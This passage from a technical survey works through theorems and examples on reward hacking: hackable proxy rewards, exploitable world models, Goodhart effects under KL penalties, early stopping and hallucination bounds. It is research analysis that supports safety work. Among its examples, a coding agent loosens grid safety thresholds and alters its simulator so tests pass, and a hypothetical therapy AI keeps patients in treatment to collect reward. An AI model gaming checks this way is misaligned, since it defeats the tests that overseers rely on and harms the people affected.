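| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | From bedroom and kitchen to attic alone: proxy 0 to 1, true 2 to 1 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | From kitchen alone to attic and bedroom: proxy 1 to 2, true 3 to 2.5 |

When the proxy omits only the kitchen, any change that raises the proxy gains at least one point from the attic or bedroom. The robot can lose at most one point by skipping the kitchen, so the true reward can't fall. When the proxy omits the bedroom too, the two omitted rooms together are worth more than the attic, so the true reward can fall. A proxy that counts rooms works as long as the two least valuable rooms, which total 2.5 points, are worth at least as much as the kitchen.

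Skalse and colleagues offer the intuition that a proxy can safely omit details if together they matter less than any single detail it includes, but this can fail. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.2 and the kitchen 0.5, and the proxy omits the kitchen. Switching from cleaning the attic and kitchen to cleaning only the bedroom raises the proxy reward from 1 to 1.2 but lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1.2. The exact test compares every pair of room combinations, and the number of pairs grows from 28 for three rooms to about 550 billion for 20.

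All this assumes that the robot follows a fixed plan. Suppose instead that it always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well. With the "safe" proxy that omits only the kitchen, its average proxy reward is 0.5 and its average true reward is 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1. The other safe pair also stops being safe once the robot can act randomly. If the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom half the time, the average room count rises from 1 to 1.5, while the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.75.

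### Why randomness makes inexact proxies hackable

The main theorem is that this always happens when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. Any two non-trivial rewards that never conflict must then rank all the policies in the set the same way. The theorem covers Markov rewards in any environment with finitely many states and actions.

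The proof uses visit counts. The visit count $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ on average, with later visits counting for less. The argument then has four steps:

1. A policy's return is linear in its visit counts: $J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$.
2. Inside an open set, small changes to the action probabilities can move the visit counts in any direction $v$ that the environment permits. The two returns change by $R_1\cdot v$ and $R_2\cdot v$.
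3. Unless one reward is a positive multiple of the other, some direction makes $R_1\cdot v$ positive and $R_2\cdot v$ negative. A small step that way gives a hackable pair. (Differences that no policy can affect, such as a constant added to every score, don't count here.)
4. Two safe rewards must therefore be proportional. Linear functions have the same slope everywhere, so agreement around one policy extends to all of them.

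In the coin-flip example, the robot cleans the attic half a time more on average and the kitchen one time less, so $v=(\tfrac12,0,-1)$. The proxy reward rises by $\tfrac12$ and the true reward falls by $\tfrac12$. A robot with fixed plans can only add or drop whole rooms, and none of those changes happens to raise one reward while lowering the other.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when bad or erratic policies are excluded. It covers the policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, and those that take one favoured action at least 99% of the time in every state, because each group contains an open set.

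For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the proxy has to equal the true reward times a fixed positive number, plus a constant that may differ between prompts. Ranking every answer correctly isn't enough. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and the proxy gives them 0, 9 and 10. A model that flips a coin between the worst and best answers averages 5 on both scales. If it switches to always giving the middle answer, its average proxy reward rises to 9 and its average true reward falls to 1.

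The theorem also implies that we can't trust a simple reward for a narrow task not to conflict with other things people care about. If a reward for washing dishes is used as a proxy for a reward that captures everything the household values, the two form a hackable pair.

### Safe proxies on finite sets, and a correction

The result is different when the system can follow only finitely many policies, like the robot with its eight fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues state that every true reward then has a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Gradually changing the true reward into its opposite produces one. The returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse. At the first tie, the altered reward is a safe proxy because every pair is either tied or ranked as before, and a tie doesn't count as a conflict.

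Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, found that this theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The simplest exception is a robot with only two policies, A and B. If the true reward favours A, any other reward favours A, favours B or ties the two, and a reward that ties them is trivial. Adding a third policy that flips a coin between A and B doesn't remove the exception. Its return is always halfway between the other two, so a tie between any two policies ties all three. Bhamidipaty and colleagues regard the missing condition as a minor oversight, and the original proof works once it is added.

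The theorem is of limited practical use even after the correction. The method starts from the true reward and removes a distinction between policies, so a designer who could use it wouldn't need a proxy. There may also be few distinctions that can be removed. Skalse and colleagues studied an example with two states and two actions, which has four fixed policies and 24 possible strict rankings. Only 12 of these rankings can come from a Markov reward, and in each of the 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can be tied without tying all four.

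For example, suppose the cleaning robot's owner doesn't care about the attic once the bedroom and kitchen are clean. A reward that adds up a value for each clean room can express this only by giving the attic a value of zero, but then the attic doesn't count when the other rooms are dirty either.

### The right reward with a wrong model of the world

Some systems plan with a world model, which predicts the result of each action. An error in the world model can cause the same trouble even if the reward is perfect. A delivery robot whose map shows a closed bridge as open will choose the route over it, although the longer road would get the parcel there sooner. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call two world models exploitable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that whenever the set of policies contains an open set, two world models are exploitable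 unless the ranking of policies is the same under both or every policy has the same return under one of them.

The earlier proof doesn't apply here because a policy's return is not linear in the world model's probabilities. The new proof compares the gradients of the two returns, which point in the direction where each return increases fastest. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small step can raise one return and lower the other. If they point in the same direction throughout an open set, the two models give the same ranking of all policies. The same argument proves the theorem about rewards as a special case.

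Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that "model exploitation persists" for finite sets of policies, but their counterexample is weak support for this. It has three policies: one earns the full reward at every step whatever the world does, one never earns anything, and one always falls in between. The ranking is the same under every world model, so no safe, inequivalent pair of world models exists, but a planner also couldn't be misled.

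Their positive result is more useful. It ignores small conflicts and looks only for cases where each model favours a different policy by more than a margin $\varepsilon$. Let rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that one model assigns differently from the other when predicting the next state. No such conflict is possible if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

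$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error $\delta$ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon to only 101 steps. A designer who wants this guarantee for long plans therefore needs an extremely accurate model.

### Whether training finds the harmful change

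The theorem about rewards proves that a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts conflicts of any size, including those that involve policies training would never reach. A dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable just because the robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change. They worry more about simple policies that do well by the true reward and poorly by the proxy. Training may pass through these early, leading developers to trust the proxy before further training makes things worse.

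They draw the practical conclusion that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized", but their theorem implies only that these rewards are almost certainly hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a looser definition, under which a policy is reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than that of a baseline policy.

The cleaning robot illustrates the difference. Suppose the unsafe proxy rewards only the attic, and the robot starts by cleaning each room with probability one half, independently of the others. Under the standard objective with a KL penalty, training multiplies the probability of every plan that includes the attic by the same factor. As the penalty weakens, the robot comes to clean the attic every time and still cleans each of the other rooms half the time, so the true reward rises from 1.5 to 2. The robot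 could have switched from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, which would have been harmful, but training didn't favour that plan over others that include the attic.

Now suppose the battery lasts for either the attic or the other two rooms, and the robot starts out equally likely to choose either. The same training lowers the true reward from 1.5 towards 1. Neither reward function has changed, so whether this proxy does harm depends on the environment.

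### A network that learns in small steps

Strictly, the theorem about open sets doesn't apply to large language models. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form $10^{25}$ sequences, far more than any model has parameters. A network therefore can't adjust its probabilities independently in every context, so the policies it can represent contain no open set. But the gradient argument also works for the network's parameters. If the gradients of the proxy and true returns point in different directions at any setting of the parameters, some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other. With billions of parameters, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two gradients pointed in exactly the same direction everywhere.

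Training doesn't make arbitrary adjustments, however. It moves roughly along the gradient of the proxy, $g_{\text{proxy}}$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the true return changes by about

$$\eta\; g_{\text{true}}\cdot g_{\text{proxy}}=\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{true}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{proxy}}\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Any angle above zero makes the pair hackable, but a small step does harm only if the angle is more than 90 degrees. A proxy that mostly points the right way will therefore improve behaviour at first.

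Training on an imperfect reward may raise the true reward at first and lower it later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) analyses training that follows the imperfect reward's steepest path through the space of visit counts, which is a solid with flat faces. If training starts in the interior and the angle between the two rewards in this space is less than 90 degrees, the true reward is certain to rise along the first straight stretch. Eventually the path reaches a face, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero and can't fall further. The path then turns to follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

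Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They drew the rewards at random, so this figure isn't an estimate for carefully designed rewards. They also proved that a designer who knows an upper limit on the angle can stop training before any fall. The stopping rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it often stopped training too soon and gave up some true reward. Finding a limit on the angle also requires some knowledge of the true reward, for example from expert judgements.

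The starting policy matters too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient training, the usual method for language models, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. They found that some hackable proxies train a model faster than the true reward does. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a decent answer 0.8 and everything else −1, and the starting model gives the decent answer far more often than the best one. With the true reward, training first concentrates probability on the decent answer, then almost stops, because the gradient nearly vanishes when one answer has almost all the probability. A proxy that wrongly scores the decent answer −1 avoids this delay, and the time saved grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer at the start.

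Shang and colleagues also proved that scoring errors matter little if they affect only answers that the starting model almost never gives. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable difference between the policy trained on the proxy and the one trained on the true reward, measured by how much probability they assign differently. In the simplest version of their setting, with the largest possible scoring errors, the two policies stay that close up to training time $T$ if the wrongly scored answers start with a total probability of at most

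$$\varepsilon\,e^{-10T}$$

Each extra unit of training time makes this limit about 22,000 times smaller. A sensible start therefore gives firm protection in a short run, but the proof doesn't rule out that a long run will find and amplify a rare answer with a mistakenly high score.

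## Proofs about how much is lost when an imperfect reward is pushed hard

The theorem on hackable pairs shows that an inexact proxy can conflict with the true reward, but not how large the loss will be. Calculating the loss requires further assumptions about what the proxy leaves out, what the system can do and how far training goes. Depending on those assumptions, the loss ranges from small to catastrophic.

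### A proxy that leaves things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy reward counts only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy reward is as high as possible.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four levels to add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. For a worked case, suppose the levels start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, and none can fall below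 0. The system raises the two measured attributes equally, and cuts the other two equally when it needs the room:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first some attention is unused, so the measured attributes can rise without lowering the others. The system then shifts attention away from diversity and well-being, which still raises the true reward until all four levels reach 5. After that the true reward falls, slowly at first, and it drops by almost 2 points while the proxy reward gains its last 0.14.

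Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. As long as one of them is above its minimum, the system can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts. Here the minimum of 0 limits the damage. Their main theorem gives the condition under which no such limit exists, which is that for every level of true reward $u$, the feasible states worth at least $u$ form a compact set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without the state becoming either infeasible or worse than $u$. If the condition holds, then for any $u$, however bad, a low enough minimum for one omitted attribute guarantees that the true reward eventually drops to $u$ or below. This is true for every starting point, every way of optimising and every increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute.

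By compactness, some state has the highest proxy reward among the feasible states worth at least $u$. From that state, the robot can slightly reduce an omitted attribute and put the freed resources into a measured one. This raises the proxy reward above that of any state worth at least $u$, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up in a state worth less than $u$.

The condition fails if people can trade attributes one for one without limit. If the true reward is the sum of two attributes and the resource limit is also on their sum, the robot can raise one by a million and lower the other by a million without making anyone worse off. The theorem applies when each further loss hurts more, or each further gain takes more resources. It also assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the measured ones for resources, and that the robot optimises until it can increase the measured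 reward no further.

The simplest remedy is to keep the robot from changing anything the proxy omits. In the example, it would then stop at 3.74, 3.74, 6 and 6, with a true reward of 19.5. But this requires protecting many things that nobody has written down.

The other remedy is to update the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true reward gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the example, an attribute at level $s$ has sensitivity $1/(2s)$, so revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 1/4 and the other two with 1/12. They prove that if the proxy counts the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, a small enough step that raises the proxy also raises the true reward. The person then checks again and changes the proxy or switches the robot off. In the example, the proxy should count revenue and engagement until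 all four levels reach 5, which is also the best possible state.

This guarantee holds only if the robot is "efficient", meaning it never reduces an omitted attribute unless doing so increases the proxy. Without that assumption, the robot might destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and not interfere with the updates. The person has to know which attributes matter most at each moment, which is easier than writing down a complete reward but not trivial for something like community well-being.

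### Effort that goes to whatever is measured

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this idea to AI models. A model divides a fixed amount of effort among $N$ qualities of its output, such as accuracy and politeness, and each quality has diminishing returns. The grader measures only the first $K$ of them. The model behaves as if quality $i$ had the weight

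$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the grader measures it}\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is the true weight, $r_i$ is the weight in the reward, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward drives behaviour instead of the true goal. The main proposition is that every unmeasured quality gets too little effort compared with the ideal division (or at best no more than the ideal, if the ideal is zero). The proof holds, because unmeasured qualities have the lowest ratio of effective weight to true weight.

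Wang and Huang then make a stronger claim, in a corollary for qualities with identical returns: a measured quality gets more effort than the ideal exactly when the reward over-weights it, meaning $r_i>w_i$. This is wrong. Suppose returns follow a square root, so that the best division gives each quality effort in proportion to the square of its effective weight. With $\lambda=0.9$ and three equally valuable qualities, the result can be:

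| Quality | True weight | Reward weight | Effective weight | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.09 | 1.4% | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 98.6% | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | not measured | 0.1 | 0.01% | 33% |

The reward over-weights quality 1, but quality 2 gets nearly all the effort because the reward over-weights it far more. The corollary fails because it compares each weight only with its true value, while the qualities compete for a fixed budget. The matching claim about under-weighted qualities fails for the same reason. With reward weights of 0.9 and 0.01, the first quality is under-weighted but still gets 97% of the effort. The quality with the highest ratio of effective to true weight does get too much effort. Wang and Huang's explanation of sycophancy therefore holds if user satisfaction is the most over-weighted quality, but a developer can't use their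 index to predict the direction of every distortion.

They describe reward hacking as a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but the proposition only establishes that the outcome falls short of the ideal, and the shortfall can be tiny. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the two measured qualities have the right weights, the total quality is about 0.1% below the ideal. Training that falls short of the ideal can also still improve a model. With one unit of effort, the division in the table gives a total quality of 1.12, compared with an ideal of 1.73. Training therefore improves a model that previously put all its effort into the third quality, which gave a total of 1.00, but worsens one that previously divided its effort evenly.

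In another proposition, about agents with many tools, Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 100 tools bring at least 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers at most 91% of the qualities in the smaller system and 10% in the larger one. Their conclusion that hacking gets worse without bound doesn't follow, because the unmeasured qualities might matter very little, and their main proposition doesn't show that the loss grows with the number of unmeasured qualities.

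One objection is that a grader could score the whole result at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score controls only one direction among thousands. But in their own model, a single score equal to the true total, $\sum_i w_iq_i$, would lead to exactly the ideal division of effort. The distortion occurs because some qualities add nothing to the score. Combining many qualities into one number does not cause it by itself.

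### Getting stuck on a stepping stone

A reward can also go wrong by counting too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* found that slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment. Its proof uses an environment with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Success leads to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there the system can stay or move to the goal, where it receives a large reward $M$ once and then returns to the common state.

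Let $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. A system that always moves on spends most of its time waiting in the common state, and its average true reward is 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives 5 points for the stepping stone, because people rightly see it as progress, and is correct everywhere else. Moving on earns an average proxy reward of 1.03 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays there for good and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Any proxy reward above 0.99 for the stepping stone has this effect, even though the goal is worth 100, while a proxy reward of 0.5 would do no harm.

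The danger arises only in environments where states with a high reward are hard to revisit and the system can remain in a state with good prospects but a poor reward. A hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder would face both conditions. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer, so a reward learned from their choices would probably value short periods of resistance. A cured patient leaves and provides no further reward, so the system could collect more by repeatedly asking the patient to resist for one minute.

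Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Under a reward learned from people, the system climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The paper presents this only as an illustration.

One possible repair, described in *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), is to change the assumed model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that someone comparing two clips of behaviour adds up the rewards within each clip. The alternative also counts the long-term prospects of the state where each clip ends, and the learner estimates rewards and prospects separately. If that model is right, people can prefer a clip that ends on the ladder without the learner treating the ladder as valuable in itself. But the three-state example shows why the separation has to be very accurate in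 some environments.

### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell an extremely capable agent to keep it from causing a catastrophe. They consider rewards that score only outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, and not how the agent achieved them. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

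Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. One is the value $V_0$ of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, a robot with random controls falls over, which is useless but not dangerous. The other is the value $\bar V$ reached when a very capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to human wishes. They assume that $\bar V$ is far lower than $V_0$, because such an agent would rearrange the world in arbitrary ways. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

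The main theorem is a lower limit on the information that the proxy reward $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$ for the agent's average result to reach the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the second baseline, and the KL term is the divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are the two numbers. The quantity $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. Because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes are possible, the reward has to identify roughly $1/p_{\text{att}}$ safe outcomes before the agent can expect to be able to reach one.

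If the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance, the reward then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues think even terabytes are feasible, but they expect the real requirement to be millions or billions of terabytes, because an outcome in their sense is a record of everything the agent observes, and safe records may be extraordinarily rare. Nobody has measured either quantity.

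The theorem also makes three strong assumptions: the designer fixes the reward in advance, the agent finds the exact best policy for the real environment, and the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about that of any other. The last is plainly false for people, since someone who objects to one blackout would object to a vast number of other possible blackouts. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of each other. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, since an agent that can't reach one outcome in a group probably can't reach the similar ones. But if one group were "the world stays much as it is", an agent could reach it by doing nothing. With $p_{\text{att}}$ close to 1, the limit in the example would fall to about 4 bits. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on the claim that no broad, easily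 reached group of outcomes has a roughly constant value.

The same paper proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information the proxy can contain, some proxy does better than $V_0$ when optimised by the right amount, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in reality. The proof limits optimisation with a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to those uninformed policies. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far their warning applies to current systems, which developers train for a limited time and then deploy with fixed parameters. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise anything in use, though it might behave as if it did. The theorem also doesn't cover a reward that people keep updating.

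### When a KL penalty protects

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine the penalty developers use with language models. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The penalty's reliability depends on how often the reference policy produces answers with extreme values of $X$, and on whether $X$ is related to $V$.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the reference policy scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, for $t$ of at least 1. The average score is then 1.5. Now take a new policy that gives answers scoring above $t$ with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The last column shows the most that the average could rise for the same divergence if scores followed a normal distribution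 with a standard deviation of 1:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | Average proxy reward | KL divergence | Largest gain with normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a new policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its divergence from the reference policy shrinks towards zero. If the extreme scores are all errors, the true reward barely changes, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. No fixed penalty on divergence prevents this. The penalised optimum would weight each answer by $e^{U/\beta}$, where $U$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ is the size of the penalty, but with heavy tails the average of this weight is infinite for every $\beta$, so the objective has no maximum.

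"Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieves nothing, not that the model does something terrible. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to produce a large divergence, in which case the true reward might still rise.

The penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. The weight then splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ for the true reward and $e^{X/\beta}$ for the error, so optimisation acts on each separately. If both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the penalised optimum raises the mean of each by $1/\beta$. Half of the apparent improvement is error, but weakening the penalty still raises the true reward.

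Independence is essential, and it is not enough for errors to be light-tailed and to average out to zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre answers, with a quality between −1 and 1, have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the grader scores all other answers perfectly. A score above 6 could come from an answer that really is that good, but mediocre answers with lucky errors are over a million times more common. However high the threshold, the average quality of the selected answers never rises above 1. (Kwa and colleagues say it tends to 0, but the correct limit is 1.)

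Kwa and colleagues then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for unusually high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, which is very little for a divergence of more than 13. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Other experiments have found overoptimisation even with a penalty in place, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is a link between error and quality rather than heavy tails.

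A reward with a maximum, such as pass or fail, can't produce unlimited inflation. But limiting the reward can introduce a new error. A stock-trading system whose reward has a floor, for example, has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. A bounded reward can also rank answers wrongly. The penalty holds back bad answers that the reference policy rarely gives. But *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the penalty doesn't separate a bad answer from a good one that the policy gives equally often.

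Other penalties may work better than the KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, another measure of how far a policy has moved, rules out unlimited inflation for a broad class of heavy tails. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that penalising large gradients worked better than a KL penalty in experiments, especially when the reward model was weak.

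### When to stop training

Unlike a KL penalty, the early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues takes account of the direction in which the policy is moving. It compares each step's gain in proxy reward with the distance the step covers in the space of visit counts, and stops training at the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$$

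Here $\theta$ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$ is the fastest the proxy reward can increase in any direction (leaving out parts of the reward that no policy can affect). The left side equals that maximum rate times the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy. The rule therefore stops training once this angle exceeds $90^\circ-\theta$. Beyond that point, the true reward could be more than 90 degrees from the step, in which case the step would lower it.

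The recommendation example has the same geometry, with the four attribute levels in place of visit counts. The proxy points in the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) and the true reward in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The first stretch, from 2, 2, 6, 6 to 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6, goes straight along the proxy. The path then bends as it follows the resource limit, and the outcome depends on what the designer believes about the angle:

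| Designer's limit on the angle | Where training stops | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 19.5 |
| 45° (the actual angle) | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| 10° (too low) | 6.96, 6.96, 1.23, 1.23 | 16.4 |

Setting the limit cautiously gives up some of the possible gain, while setting it with too much confidence allows most of the damage. With the correct angle, the rule stops exactly at the peak, but only because the true reward in this example is the worst one possible at that angle. The true reward is usually not the worst case, so the rule often stops too soon. Karwowski and colleagues found in their experiments that stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, and that the loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding any fall in the true reward is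 essential.

Applying it to a language model would be hard because the visit counts would have to cover every partial answer the model might write. Estimating them from samples takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

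## Theory of hallucination: why errors remain and why grading rewards guessing

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Such errors begin during pretraining, the initial training on next-token prediction, before any reinforcement learning. The resulting model is called a base model. Later training can make hallucinations rarer, but some ways of scoring answers work against this.

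### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts from other facts. One example is the claim that a certain woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody can tell from other sentences about lunch whether it is true. Arithmetic facts are not arbitrary in this sense, because they follow rules that a model can learn.

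We can use the training data to estimate how many arbitrary facts are missing from it. Suppose the data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone who appears in no other statement. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't mention that person. A new statement from the same source should resemble the one we removed, so it has about a 20% chance of concerning someone the model has never seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

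A good predictor of text has to allow for these unseen facts. Calibration usually means that stated confidence matches how often an answer is right. For a model that generates text, Kalai and Vempala instead require that statements the model produces with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. A model that only repeated its training data would not be calibrated, because it would put all of its probability on statements that make up only 80% of new text. A calibrated model has to put at least about 20% of its probability on birthdays it hasn't seen. It can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

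In the simplest version of their theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{share of facts seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\times\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents. The theorem assumes error-free training data, at most one arbitrary fact per document, and no way to tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true. The third term is negligible for sandwich sentences because the false ones far outnumber the true ones. For birthdays the term is 300/364, or about 0.82, so the theorem guarantees nothing when 20% of the facts appear once. A later theorem covers this case.

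The argument doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to books and articles, a notorious kind of hallucination, because most real publications appear many times in the training data. They suggest other causes, such as limited model capacity. They also warn that their result doesn't mean hallucination is inevitable, because further training of the base model can reduce it while making the model less calibrated.

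Poor calibration alone is not enough, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the word innovation for the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of unseen statements. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most $K/|U|$, so on average

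$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{innovation}\times\left(1-\frac{K}{|U|}\right)$$

A badly calibrated model that makes new statements 5% of the time therefore hallucinates almost 5% of the time. Calibration matters in the earlier theorem because it forces the model to innovate when many facts are missing. Das and Srivastava also show that more training data can't eliminate hallucination if the model keeps innovating. But a model that correctly adds two numbers it has never seen together is also innovating. The assumption about unseen statements excludes such cases, so their result applies to arbitrary facts and not to everything new a model might say.

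### Generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them

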